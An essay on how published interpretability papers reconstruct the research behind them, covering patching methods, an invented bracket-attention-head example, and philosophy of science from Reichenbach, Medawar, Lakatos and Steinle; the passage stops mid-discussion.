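# Published discovery narratives and the actual research process in interpretability

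## What does an interpretability paper report, and what can it leave out?

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. A neural network is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program does well at some task. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

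An interpretability paper presents claims and evidence, and through the order of its argument it also states or implies how the result arose. This account, the published narrative, may not match what happened in the months before publication. The same researchers often describe a less orderly process in blog posts, interviews and notes, and for a few of the field's best-known discoveries, enough of this material survives to compare the two accounts.

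### Neurons, heads, features and circuits

A network works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers from the layer before and passes on a new list, and a neuron is one position in such a list. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies an image-recognition network in which a neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The numbers that neurons pass on, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

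Most language models, the networks behind chatbots, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer includes attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes three short lists for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values, weighted by those proportions. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, gives the formula as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax produces the proportions. Some heads have roles that are easy to describe, such as a "previous token head",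 which attends mainly to the token before the current one.

Some neurons come close to representing a single thing. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves at one particular angle, but the same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, still teaches why single neurons make poor units of interpretation. Researchers therefore talk about features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted mix of neurons, that corresponds to something a person can recognise. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent features as directions. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as a car detector that draws on detectors for wheels and windows.

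### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations without changing the network. To test whether a language model registers the tense of a sentence, for example, they might feed it a few thousand sentences, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to tell past from present. If the probe does well on new sentences, the information is probably there in some form. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) repeats an old worry that a high score can reflect the power of the probe more than the contents of the network, and Naseem adds that the network may not use the information.

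To learn what a network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation they set some activations to zero and see what breaks. This is rather blunt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations carry the facts that the sentence is English, that it is about the Colosseum, and that it states a location, and ablation can damage any of these. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another, lets the researcher vary one of them and hold the others still:

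1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one layer with the saved output from the Louvre run.
3. Check how far the model's scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Do the same for every other layer.

The swap changes the answer at the layers that process the landmark and recall its location. It will not reveal a layer that only detects that the text is English, because both prompts are in English.

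The result of a patching experiment depends on choices that are easy to overlook. If a model needs two components to answer correctly, corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the answer. But restoring only one of them in a corrupted run doesn't fix the answer, so both components look irrelevant. The result also depends on the prompts and on how the output is scored, which is why *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats the advice to treat patching as evidence of a causal contribution under one specified setup. A paper describes the setup the researchers settled on, but it need not list the ones they tried first.

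Heimersheim and Nanda also note that researchers use patching both to explore and to confirm. In exploratory work, researchers patch components one at a time across the whole model to get an idea of which are involved. In confirmatory work, they already suspect a circuit and patch many components at once to check that it accounts for the behaviour. Both kinds of experiment can appear in the same results section.

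### One finding, two stories

Here is an invented finding. A small language model writes computer code and reliably closes its brackets. Patching shows that one attention head matters far more than any other for this, and that the head attends from the current token back to the last bracket still open. The paper might begin like this:

> A model that closes its brackets must keep track of which ones are open. We hypothesised that an attention head does this by attending to the most recent open bracket. We patched every head in the model and found one that behaves as predicted.

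Or like this:

> We patched every head in the model to see which ones affect its punctuation. To our surprise, a single head accounted for most of the effect on closing brackets. We then inspected that head and found that it attends to the most recent open bracket.

A paper can present the same attention head, graphs and numbers in either of two narratives. In a hypothesis-test narrative, researchers start with an idea and then run an experiment to check it. In a surprise narrative, they look and find a result they didn't expect.

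The order still matters to a reader who is deciding how much to believe. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (May 2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tells researchers to keep track of which results they had before they formulated a claim and which came after. A prediction that a planned experiment confirms is more impressive than an interpretation of results already in hand. Such a prediction can still mislead. Nanda recalls predicting the algorithm a small network would learn and feeling very confident once the evidence came in, but follow-up work showed that the network was doing something else. The bracket head therefore deserves some credit for passing a test if the first telling is right, and a different sort of credit if the second is, since nobody could then accuse the team of seeing what it hoped to see.

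The actual research may fit neither version. Suppose the team spent a month looking for a neuron that counts indentation and gave up. One member then noticed an odd head in a plot drawn for another purpose, guessed wrongly that it tracked quotation marks, and then guessed that it tracked brackets. The team ran the patching experiment that appears in the paper only after that. An honest author could shorten this history into either version, because the idea came before the experiment and the head was a surprise.

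Papers often combine the case for a theory with some account of how the research went. Olah and colleagues build *Zoom In* around three "speculative claims" about features and circuits, which they compare to the claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, and much of the essay reads like a theory with its supporting evidence. But they also write that they expected the connections between neurons to be a mess and found orderly structure instead, and that they had not anticipated one family of neurons, which detects a boundary between fine and coarse texture. They credit thousands of hours of studying neurons for their confidence in the first claim, that neurons are usually understandable, and they acknowledge that others had made similar claims before. It is hard to tell from the essay alone whether they started with that claim or arrived at it by studying neurons.

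### Writing up as a separate stage

Nanda had described the larger process a few weeks earlier in *How I Think About My Research Process*, which he posted on 26 April 2025. He divides the work after choosing a problem into three stages, each with its own aim: exploration, understanding and distillation.

The aim of exploration is to gain information. Researchers often begin without knowing the right question. Nanda gives the example of starting with "what changes in an LLM during chat fine-tuning?" (training a language model to hold conversations), or with only a feeling that there must be something interesting about chat models. They run many quick experiments, plot the results in different ways and follow their curiosity. Understanding begins when they have a hypothesis definite enough to write down, for example that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the marker that ends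 a turn. They then try to convince themselves that it is true or false, and often have to return to exploration when an experiment turns out to make no sense. Once they are fairly convinced, they begin distillation, which aims to compress the findings into a few claims and defend them to other people.

In the post, Nanda remarks in passing that most of the work of exploration often goes into discovering the right kind of question, and that turning that question into a precise hypothesis is often easy afterwards. A paper that opened with the hypothesis about the end-of-turn marker would start around the middle of the project.

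Writing up results also leads to new experiments. Nanda sets a higher standard for convincing outsiders than for convincing oneself, because outsiders are more sceptical and have seen less. He suggests that near the end, if time allows, researchers go back and run a more decisive experiment, using everything they have learned. A paper's main experiment may therefore be one of the last to be run, done when the authors already believed the answer. It can be excellent evidence for their claim but show almost nothing about how they came to make it.

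Then there is the matter of what to drop. For Nanda a paper should present one to three specific claims, while the project behind it is often "a mess of fun results, confusions, insights, and remaining mysteries". Authors have to cut much of the mess or move it to appendices, which few people read. He regrets one loss in particular: what the team misunderstood for months, how its experiments went wrong, and what its members suspect but cannot fully defend. These reasons for cutting are respectable. Others are less so, and Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, warns against choosing a narrative because it looks good, overstating results to seem more publishable, and keeping quiet about limitations. (Philosophers and historians of science have explanations of their own for the gap between papers and research.)

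This is one person's advice, based on supervising more than 20 papers, and he does not claim to follow it himself. It doesn't show how any particular discovery was made. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini makes a similar division in *how to win a best paper award*, treating finding an idea, doing the technical work and writing the paper as separate parts of the job. If researchers work roughly this way, they decide near the end how to order a paper.

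### What else there is to read

Some of what a paper omits survives elsewhere. How much it is worth depends on when somebody made it, and for whom.

Researchers write notes during the work for themselves and their collaborators, and Nanda recommends keeping a running document of the most interesting results. Dated notes are the closest thing to a record of what researchers expected before they saw the results, but outsiders seldom see them. Code is also written during the work, but authors usually release it with the paper so that others can check or build on the result. Nanda values shared code because it shows a team's exact process. He also tells authors to make sure that it runs on a fresh machine and to add instructions and a demonstration. Code prepared this way shows how to reproduce the result, but it may well leave out the abandoned attempts.

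Researchers publish interim reports while a project is still going, mainly for colleagues in the field. *Zoom In* opened one such series, the Circuits thread in the online journal Distill. In *Thread*, which introduces the series, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) call it a "living document" and invite corrections. A copy of the thread's front page on Longterm Wiki includes a notice that readers should treat the contents as early-stage exploratory research.

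Authors write contribution statements when the paper is finished, for readers who want to know who deserves credit. These statements can also reveal the order of events, because giving credit sometimes means saying who noticed something first. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), about attention heads that continue a repeated pattern (after "A B … A" they predict "B"), has 26 authors and includes a statement of who did what. The statement in *Curve Circuits* (2021), a later article in the Distill series, opens with the remark that contributions are hard to separate from one paper to the next. Comparing successive versions of a paper can also show when a claim or framing first appeared. The induction heads paper, for example, appeared as a web article on 8 March 2022 and as a preprint that September.

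Blog posts, interviews and talks mostly come after the paper. A companion blog post is for fellow researchers and can include things that reviewers would not allow. Nanda recommends writing one to record the knowledge that papers leave out. An interview is for a podcast's listeners, and the host picks the questions. On AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk research, Daniel Filan questioned Nanda about three papers Nanda had worked on, in an episode released almost eleven months after the induction heads article. A talk is for the people in the room. It can come very soon after the work is published, as when Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, presented two blog posts he had put out the day before. It can also come late enough that the paper has become teaching material. In *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, Nanda went through the paper on video with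 Charles Frye, for people who had not read it. When someone who did the work describes it afterwards, the account is a retrospective. That person already knows how the work turned out, which is a reason to treat the account with care.

### Did theory guide the discovery?

These comparisons are meant to show whether readers can tell from papers that theory guided a discovery. A theory guided a discovery if it came first and changed what researchers looked for, and therefore what they found. A theory that fits the result or is cited in the introduction did not necessarily do this.

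A paper's methods give some clues about what the researchers had in mind before an experiment. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches to interpretability. One starts from the parts of a network and asks what each part does. The other starts from a concept and looks for parts that correspond to it, often with a probe. Training a probe requires choosing what it should detect, so a paper that reports a probe shows that someone had chosen a concept before that experiment. It doesn't show how many concepts the team had already tried, or whether the idea came from an established theory or a stray plot. A patching sweep requires only a behaviour and a pair of prompts in advance, but researchers with a strong theory also run sweeps.

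If theories led people to the field's best results, there is a case for spending more effort on theory, but if people mostly got there by looking around with good tools, it makes more sense to build tools and let researchers explore. Nanda leaned toward the second approach on AXRP when he said that being too goal-directed can be a mistake in basic science. Papers are the easiest evidence to get on how the results were found, but in the bracket example they would have supported whichever answer the authors' choice of opening happened to suggest.

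## Why do scientific papers differ from the research behind them?

The bracket story is fiction, but scientists in older fields have described doing much the same thing. In 1961 the biologist François Jacob and two colleagues published a paper in Nature on messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. Grinnell (2003), in *Everyday Practice of Science*, describes how the paper is organized. It begins with the prevailing views, proposes a new hypothesis that an experiment could test, describes the experiment and its results, and ends by confirming the new hypothesis and rejecting the old one. Many papers, perhaps most, have this plot, and Grinnell thinks that scientists impose it on what actually happened. Jacob himself wrote in a memoir that writing a paper means replacing the real order of events with "what appears as the logical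 order", the one researchers would have followed if they had known the conclusion from the start.

Jutta Schickore, a historian and philosopher of science, surveyed the literature on how scientific papers relate to the research behind them in *Doing Science, Writing Science* (2008). She found general agreement that what scientists do differs from what they later say they did. Opinions vary widely on what follows from this. One Nobel laureate called the scientific paper a fraud, while some philosophers have thought that only the tidy published version was worth their attention.

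### Reichenbach's two contexts

The standard vocabulary for this difference comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Reichenbach argued that epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, should not try to describe how scientists actually think. Even good scientists' thinking is vague, shifts about and skips steps that a complete argument would need, so a theory of knowledge can't both match it and be logically complete.

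Reichenbach left the actual thinking to psychologists and gave philosophers a substitute to study, the rational reconstruction, a term he borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. It sets out the steps of a line of thought "in a way in which they ought to occur", so that they form a consistent system. He illustrated this with publication, since a mathematician finds a theorem in one way and presents it to the public in another. He called the finding the context of discovery and the presentation the context of justification, and said that epistemology deals only with justification.

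*On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht, 2018) uses Einstein as an example to show how someone would make such a reconstruction. Einstein recalled that he took seven years to get from an early realisation about gravity to his general theory of relativity because it is not easy to free oneself from traditional notions of space and time. A philosopher reconstructing his reasoning would write down the evidence and the logical links, add any premises that Einstein took for granted, and leave out the detours and how long the work took.

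But Reichenbach required the philosopher's reconstruction to stay close to the original thinking, a condition he called the postulate of correspondence. As Aufrecht reads it, the scientist must be able to recognise the result as what he or she meant all along. If the original reasoning contained a mistake, the reconstruction keeps it and makes it easier to see, whereas Carnap's reconstructions contain only justified steps. For Reichenbach, a reconstruction is a cleaned-up description of the scientist's reasoning, and deciding whether that reasoning is good is a separate job, which he called the critical task.

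It is less clear whether the postulate requires a paper to keep the order of events. Suppose a researcher notices an attention head in a plot, guesses that it tracks brackets, and then sees that this would have been sensible to predict. A write-up that starts with the prediction keeps every logical link between the idea and the evidence, and the researcher might well recognise it as what he or she meant. Reichenbach remarked that people often feel they understand their own thoughts only when they see them reconstructed. That is a good reason to write papers this way, but it also suggests how an author could mistake the reconstruction for a memory. Historians have checked this possibility by comparing scientists' recollections with their notebooks.

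Reichenbach also wrote that a published proof or theory only "almost" corresponds to a rational reconstruction. Scientists abbreviate and make mistakes, so the match isn't exact. He used the comparison to explain a philosophical idea, not to report a finding about how papers come to be written, and he expected his readers to know already that papers differ from the research behind them.

### Medawar's charge of fraud

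The immunologist Peter Medawar, who shared the 1960 Nobel Prize in medicine, thought the difference did real harm. In his BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, Medawar (1964) argued that it is, because scientists misrepresent the thinking that led to the work. He did not mean that papers contain false data or wrong interpretations.

His evidence is the form of a typical biology paper. The introduction describes the field, and in a section on previous work the authors concede that others have made some fumbling progress towards the truth. He has no objection to the methods section that follows. His objections start with the results, where convention requires the authors to present facts without discussing what they mean. They have to pretend that the mind is "an empty vessel" into which information flows for no reason they have disclosed. They wait until the discussion to ask whether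 the information means anything, as if they had not already considered the question.

Medawar argues that this form makes sense only if science proceeds by induction, which in its crude version means that scientists begin with simple, unprejudiced observations and that general truths somehow grow out of them. He blames the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill for the idea and gives three reasons for rejecting it:

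- There is no unprejudiced observation. What people notice depends on what they have seen before.
- Mill treated discovering a general truth and proving it as one operation. They do coincide in deduction, since someone who derives a theorem from axioms has found it and proved it at the same time. In experimental science they are separate acts.
- A generalisation contains more information than the observations behind it, so nobody can arrive at it from them with certainty.

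Medawar adds an example of induction in practice. Mass Observation, a British movement, set out to record what people did and said in pubs, on trains and elsewhere, hoping that a great generalisation would emerge. As far as he could tell, nothing important emerged.

Medawar replaced induction with a view he had learned from the philosopher Karl Popper, that scientists start with an expectation about how an inquiry will turn out. This expectation guides which observations they treat as relevant and which experiments they do. It is a guess, and no logical method produces it. Scientists then use logic to deduce what would be the case if the guess were true, and check whether it is. If the prediction fails, they must drop or change the hypothesis; if it succeeds, the hypothesis "remains on probation". A paper in the usual form hides the guess that guided the work, so Medawar wanted scientists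 to put the discussion first and to stop being ashamed that their hypotheses came to them by odd routes.

Medawar's argument against induction is stronger than the account of research he offers in its place. He admits to some exaggeration, and he does not compare any paper with a record of the work behind it, leaving the evidence to later speakers. He also moves quickly from the claim that every observer has some expectations to the claim that every experiment begins with a hypothesis. A researcher who patches every head in a model expects some heads to matter more than others. That expectation explains why the researcher ran the sweep, but it is far too weak to predict which head will stand out or what it does. Medawar does not consider whether such work can count as exploratory experimentation in its own right, because he holds that exploratory work also begins with a hypothesis.

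Gross, in *What's Right About Scientific Writing*, takes the charge to be that authors are dishonest. Medawar's talk is less accusatory on this point than its title. He notes that editors often insist on the form he dislikes, and he thinks many scientists sincerely misunderstand their own methods.

### Feigned observation and feigned prediction

The messenger RNA paper already had more or less the arrangement he recommended as a remedy, with a hypothesis first and the facts after it, yet Jacob still described paper-writing as replacing the real order with a logical one. When a paper opens with a hypothesis, readers can tell that the authors had it by the time they wrote the introduction, but not whether they had it before the experiments.

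Medawar worried about feigned induction, in which researchers test a definite idea and then write as if they had gathered the facts with no idea in mind. Researchers can just as easily feign a prior hypothesis by finding something, working out what it means, and then writing as if they had predicted it. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known". Someone who followed Medawar's advice but otherwise worked as before could do this by accident, because the hypothesis that survived the project is the natural one to put at the top of the paper.

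Either opening of the bracket paper could misrepresent how the team found the head. "To our surprise" would be false if the team had been looking for it, and "we hypothesised" would be false if they had found it by accident. Readers who suspect that papers in general are too tidy still don't know which way to correct a particular one. It would be a mistake to conclude from Medawar that every reported surprise hides a theory, or from Jacob that every reported theory hides an accident.

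### What an observer saw in a laboratory

Medawar argued from the layout of papers and Jacob from memory, but the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina observed scientists at work. She did this in Berkeley from October 1976 to October 1977, according to Havstad's *Forty Years after Laboratory Life*. The group worked on plant proteins, including their chemistry, toxicology and production technology, according to her article *The Scientist as an Analogical Reasoner*, published under the earlier form of her name, Knorr.

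*New developments in science studies*, Knorr-Cetina's review of her own and similar studies, describes laboratory work as a long series of selections. In her example, scientists might choose between a filter and a centrifuge based on speed, energy use, the expected outcome, or which machine they can get access to. The criterion is also a choice, and somebody in another laboratory could have chosen a different one. Often the decision emerges without anyone deliberately making it. A methods section records that the scientists used a centrifuge, but it would not normally mention that they did so because the filter was in use that week.

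Karin Knorr-Cetina's *The Manufacture of Knowledge* (1981) follows one research effort from the laboratory to publication and compares the first draft of the paper with the final version. In revising the draft, the scientists deleted some statements, changed how strongly they asserted others, and rearranged the text. In the laboratory, their reasons for doing the work had a lot to do with local opportunities, but the paper gave reasons that any reader in the field could accept.

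The authors made these changes after the experiments that the paper reports, so new experimental results can't explain why a sentence disappeared or a claim became weaker. The explanation must lie in what the authors thought they could defend or what they expected readers to accept. Revision need not make a paper less accurate about the result, and softening an overconfident sentence makes its account of the proteins more accurate. But the same round of editing can remove the last traces of how the work began, and a reader of the final version would have no way to tell.

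According to Knorr-Cetina's summary, Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, who studied a laboratory in La Jolla, California, sorted scientists' statements into five types, ranging from open speculation to facts that everyone takes for granted and no longer qualifies. Much of the laboratory's work aimed to move a statement up this scale until others accepted it as a fact associated with its author's name. Knorr-Cetina notes that a proven fact may have begun as the smell of a chemical reaction or as somebody's joke, origins that a paper would leave out.

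Her comparison of the drafts covers one group in one field in the 1970s, so it can't show how often papers change in these ways. But she was there during the research, so she didn't have to rely on what the scientists remembered. She also drew a more radical conclusion, that scientists construct the objects they study more than they describe them. Someone who rejects this and thinks the proteins were there all along can still accept everything she reports about how the paper changed.

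### The paper as an argument

Many scientists would be untroubled by this. They might reply that a paper is an argument for a result, and that the argument's quality doesn't depend on how its author thought of it. A proof that a mathematician sees in a dream is no weaker for it. Medawar's own premises support this defence. He insists that having an idea and testing it are separate acts, and that only the testing is a matter of logic. If so, a paper can omit where an idea came from without omitting any part of the test.

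According to Schickore's *Genres of justification*, most historians and philosophers agree that scientists present what they believe to be their strongest justifications in publications, not in the laboratory. The paper is therefore the place to judge whether a result is believable, because by then the scientists have had time to collect their best evidence and answer objections. A diary of the project would contain the same evidence in a worse order, mixed with much that turned out to be irrelevant. It is also reasonable for scientists to change the question if an experiment answers a more interesting one than it was designed to answer, since organising the paper around the question that failed would not help readers.

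Separating arguments from their origins also has a political use. According to the historian of philosophy Don Howard, whose work Aufrecht reports, Reichenbach's distinction can be read partly as a defence against the Nazi attack on "Jewish science". If we evaluate a theory separately from the thoughts of the person who proposed it, the fact that Einstein was Jewish is no reason to dismiss relativity.

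The defence seems to hold fully for a proof, since a reader can check every step. For an experiment, it depends on how the researchers arrived at the claim. Suppose a team tests twenty unrelated hypotheses, all of them false, at the usual threshold, which lets a false hypothesis pass 5% of the time. The chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the team then reports only the hypothesis that passed, as though it had been the idea from the beginning, readers will think the risk of a fluke was 5%. The data are genuine and the reasoning looks the same on the page, but the argument is much weaker because the paper leaves out the other tests.

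If patching the bracket head reliably changes whether the model closes its brackets, the head matters for closing brackets, however the team found it. The reliability of the team's interpretation depends more on how they arrived at it. They may have looked at the head's behaviour on fifty prompts and tried several descriptions before finding one that fitted, and a description chosen this way will fit those fifty prompts better than it fits others. Once the team has tested the description on new prompts and reported the results, its origin no longer matters to readers who only want to know what the head does.

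Schickore also points out that a research project usually produces a series of texts rather than a single paper, such as a conference report, an article, a review, a handbook chapter and a proposal for more funding, and that authors may justify the same claim differently in each. By the time a result reaches a textbook, scientists have removed most of its original context. She thinks philosophers should study these differences and asks whether any kind of text gives a "more scientific" justification than the others.

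### Lakatos and the footnotes

In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed that historians of science should reconstruct research, as scientists already did. He wanted historians and philosophers to learn from each other. Philosophers had several theories of what makes science rational. One held that scientists generalise from facts, and another that they make bold guesses and try to refute them. Lakatos had his own theory about long-running research programmes. A historian could adopt any of these theories and use it to select the events it explains.

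Lakatos called the result internal history. Everything else was external history, which he left to psychologists and sociologists. In *Beyond footnotes*, Schindler discusses Lakatos's example of inductivism, the view that scientists generalise from facts. An inductivist can explain why Kepler concluded that planets move in ellipses, since Kepler inferred it from Tycho Brahe's unusually precise observations. But an inductivist cannot explain why scientists collect some facts and not others, so has to leave that to external history.

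The uproar was over Lakatos's suggestion that one way to handle the differences was to tell the internal history in the main text and mention in the footnotes how actual history had "misbehaved". He went further and said that internal history might sometimes be a "radically improved version" of the facts. He once did this himself when writing about the chemist William Prout, who believed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. In the main text, Lakatos wrote that Prout held this belief while knowing that chlorine's atomic weight is 35.5, which makes Prout a good example of a scientist who sticks with a research programme despite contrary evidence. Prout actually thought the weight was 36, as Lakatos acknowledged in a footnote.

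The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn replied that this was "not history at all but philosophy fabricating examples". The philosopher Larry Laudan likewise objected to making up beliefs for historical figures in order to score philosophical points. Kuhn and Ernan McMullin also both raised a logical problem. Lakatos wanted to use history to test philosophical theories of science. He argued, for instance, that Popper's theory fails because it implies that Newton's brilliant followers were irrational to keep their physics when it couldn't account for the orbit of Mercury. But if a philosopher first rewrites the past so that scientists behave as a theory requires, the past will agree with the theory whether or not the theory is right.

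Lakatos later called the footnote remark an unsuccessful joke. Schindler thinks the remark has hidden a more sensible idea. Besides internal and external history, Lakatos recognised actual history, the whole stock of facts from which a historian draws both. One can then compare theories of science by how many of these facts each makes rational, and prefer the theory with the most. Nanay (2010), in *Rational Reconstruction Reconsidered*, also uses Lakatos to argue that historians need the history of scientific ideas together with the history of the scientists who had them. These more generous readings seem right to me in spirit, but only if one takes seriously Schindler's explicit condition that nobody may distort the facts to suit the theory, which means establishing what happened before comparing theories.

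The same condition applies to claims about interpretability. If someone collects the field's best papers to find out whether theory leads to discoveries, and the authors arranged their work as tests of hypotheses, most of the collection will seem to confirm that hypotheses come first. Here the authors did the reconstructing, rather than a historian, and they had respectable reasons, but the test is as circular as the one Kuhn complained about. A larger collection would not help, because a count of interpretability papers that open with a hypothesis would measure how people in the field like to write. Lean, Rivelli and Pence see a tension of this kind in using computer analysis of large bodies of articles to do philosophy of science, since it is widely accepted that articles idealise the research.

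### What a reader can ask of a reconstruction

The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene has suggested that the useful core of Reichenbach's distinction is the difference between describing what happened and evaluating a claim. Aufrecht quotes a version by Thomas Sturm and Gerd Gigerenzer, in which one can ask of any claim how somebody came to accept it and whether it is justified. Aufrecht doubts that this is quite what Reichenbach meant, but it helps sort the questions a reader might have about the bracket head paper.

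A reader can tell from the paper alone whether the patching results support the claim about brackets, which assumptions the argument needs, and what other explanation might fit the same graphs. With the code and the model, the reader can also rerun the experiment. These checks work even if the introduction's story of the discovery is untrue. But the reader can't establish from the paper alone whether the idea came before the plot, how many other ideas the team dropped, why the team examined heads instead of neurons, or whether it would have found the head without any theory. Answering those questions takes material from the time of the research, or at least an account that doesn't depend on the paper.

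Some questions belong to both groups. Whether a result confirmed a prediction and how many hypotheses the team tried are facts about the past, but they also affect how much to believe the result. The sentence "We hypothesised that an attention head does this" is the starting point of an argument. It is also a claim that the team had this idea before running an experiment, and the argument can be sound even if that claim is false.

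## What would it mean for theory to have guided a discovery?

Even if the bracket team's sentence is true and the team had its hypothesis before it ran the experiment, the hypothesis may have made no difference. If the team was going to patch every head anyway, it would have found the same head with no hypothesis or a wrong one. To tell whether the hypothesis guided the discovery, one has to know what the team did with it.

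### Five uses of a theory

Researchers may use a theory to choose their question. Computer scientists have long known that matching brackets nested to any depth requires memory that can grow with the depth. A team that knows this might study brackets instead of indentation, because something in a model that matches brackets has to keep track of which ones are open.

Researchers may also get their concepts and tools from a theory. The bracket team could hardly describe its finding without the concept of an attention head, and it would not have tried patching unless it thought a network has parts whose effects it could tell apart.

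With a more definite theory, a team can predict a specific result. If the theory implies that some head attends to the most recent open bracket, the team knows what pattern to look for and will notice if it isn't there.

A theory can also make an existing result surprising. Suppose another group reported a year ago that the model still closes its brackets when any single head is removed, and nobody found this odd. The team then adopts a theory that one head alone is responsible for closing brackets. The old result now seems to conflict with the theory, so the team looks for a second head that takes over when the first is removed.

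Or researchers may use a theory only to explain a result they already have. The team finds the head in a sweep, hears about the theory of nested brackets from a colleague, and cites it in the first paragraph of the paper.

### Taking the theory away

To credit a theory with guiding a discovery is to claim that the same people, with the same model, tools and time, would have searched differently without it. They might have run other experiments, or looked at the same plots and followed up something else.

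A theory that only explains a result afterwards fails this test. The team has already found the head when the colleague mentions nested brackets, so without the conversation, every experiment up to that point would have been the same and only the paper's introduction would have changed. The theory may well suggest the team's next experiment, in which case it would have guided the next discovery.

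For the other uses, whether theory guided the discovery depends on the details. Suppose the team has a prediction about brackets and patches all 144 heads in its model. If one head has a far larger effect than the rest, the prediction did not help the team find it. If thirty heads have moderate effects and the team starts with the one that fits its prediction, the prediction probably did help.

Theory can also guide a discovery to a greater or lesser degree. If a team's theory leads it to an attention head on Monday, and a sweep planned for Tuesday would have found the same head, the theory saved only a day. A false theory can also lead people to a real discovery. Nobody can rerun a project without the theory, so we can only estimate how much it helped.

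### Dufay and the two electricities

Medawar took from Popper the view that research starts with a hypothesis. In *Exploratives Experimentieren*, the historian of science Friedrich Steinle points out that Popper's most famous book gave the theory of experiment just two paragraphs, and treated experiment only as a way to answer questions posed by theory. Steinle thinks a good deal of important work doesn't proceed this way. In *Entering New Fields* (1997), he explained that scientists also do what he calls exploratory experimentation, typically when they have no theory of the phenomenon and perhaps not even settled concepts for it.

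Exploratory experimentation is more orderly than poking around. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, identifies four features of Steinle's account. Experimenters systematically vary many conditions. They look for regularities, often of the form "if this, then that". They often have to revise their concepts or invent new ones to state these regularities. And they try to reduce the apparatus to what the effect requires, so that the regularity is easy to see.

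One of Steinle's cases is the French chemist Charles Dufay, who in the early 1730s tested a great range of materials to see how they behaved when rubbed. Otto von Guericke had already watched a rubbed ball of sulphur attract a feather and then repel it. Dufay turned such observations into the rule that an electrified body attracts a light object, electrifies it on contact, and then repels it. He used a rubbed glass tube to keep a piece of gold leaf floating in the air, then brought a rubbed piece of copal, a resin, near the leaf. He expected the copal to repel the leaf because both were electrified, but the copal attracted it.

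Dufay then tested other materials and found that they fell into two groups. Glass, rock crystal and wool belonged to one, and resins such as copal and amber to the other. Electrified bodies repelled others of their own group and attracted those of the other. In the account that *A History of Science* reprints, he wrote that "chance has thrown in my way another principle", which was that there are two distinct electricities.

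This surprise narrative is fair as far as it goes, since no theory had led him to expect two electricities. But he was testing one material after another, so he was going to hold a resin near a glass-charged leaf sooner or later. His rule also made the result look wrong, which changed what he did next. Without it, he might have dismissed the copal as just another rubbed object attracting a light one.

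Colaço notes in *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation* that philosophers in this debate use "theory" broadly, for any representations or claims about a topic. In that sense, theory did guide Dufay, although the theory was a generalisation from his own recent experiments and turned out to be only partly right. No theory of what electricity is seems to have guided him in the same way.

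A paper may open with a concept that was formed during the research itself, and this can mislead later readers. André-Marie Ampère, another of Steinle's subjects, started experimenting in 1820 after Hans Christian Ørsted unexpectedly found that an electric current moves a magnetic needle. Ampère's *Memoir Presented to the Royal Academy of Sciences, October 2, 1820* (2025 translation) opens by defining electric tension and electric current, but Blondel and Benseghir (2017) argue that the concept of current came out of this work. Ampère had put one compass above his battery and another above the connecting wire, and the experiment supported the idea of a single quantity that is the same in the battery and the wire. Someone who read only the memoir could easily think that he had the concept before he began the experiments.

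### Does all observation depend on theory?

An old objection to calling any of this exploratory is that seeing is "theory-laden", meaning that what people already know shapes what they observe. The philosopher N. R. Hanson argued for this in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) by imagining the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe on a hill at dawn. Kepler thinks the sun is fixed and the earth moves, while Tycho thinks the reverse. Hanson granted that in some sense they see the same thing, but in another sense Tycho sees the sun rise and Kepler sees the horizon drop away from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* extends the point to the models that scientists use to make and interpret observations.

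If Hanson is right, it may seem that no discovery ever comes from the bottom up. A visitor who had never heard of transformers would see only a grid of coloured squares in the bracket team's patching plot, because it takes a fair amount of theory to see which attention heads matter.

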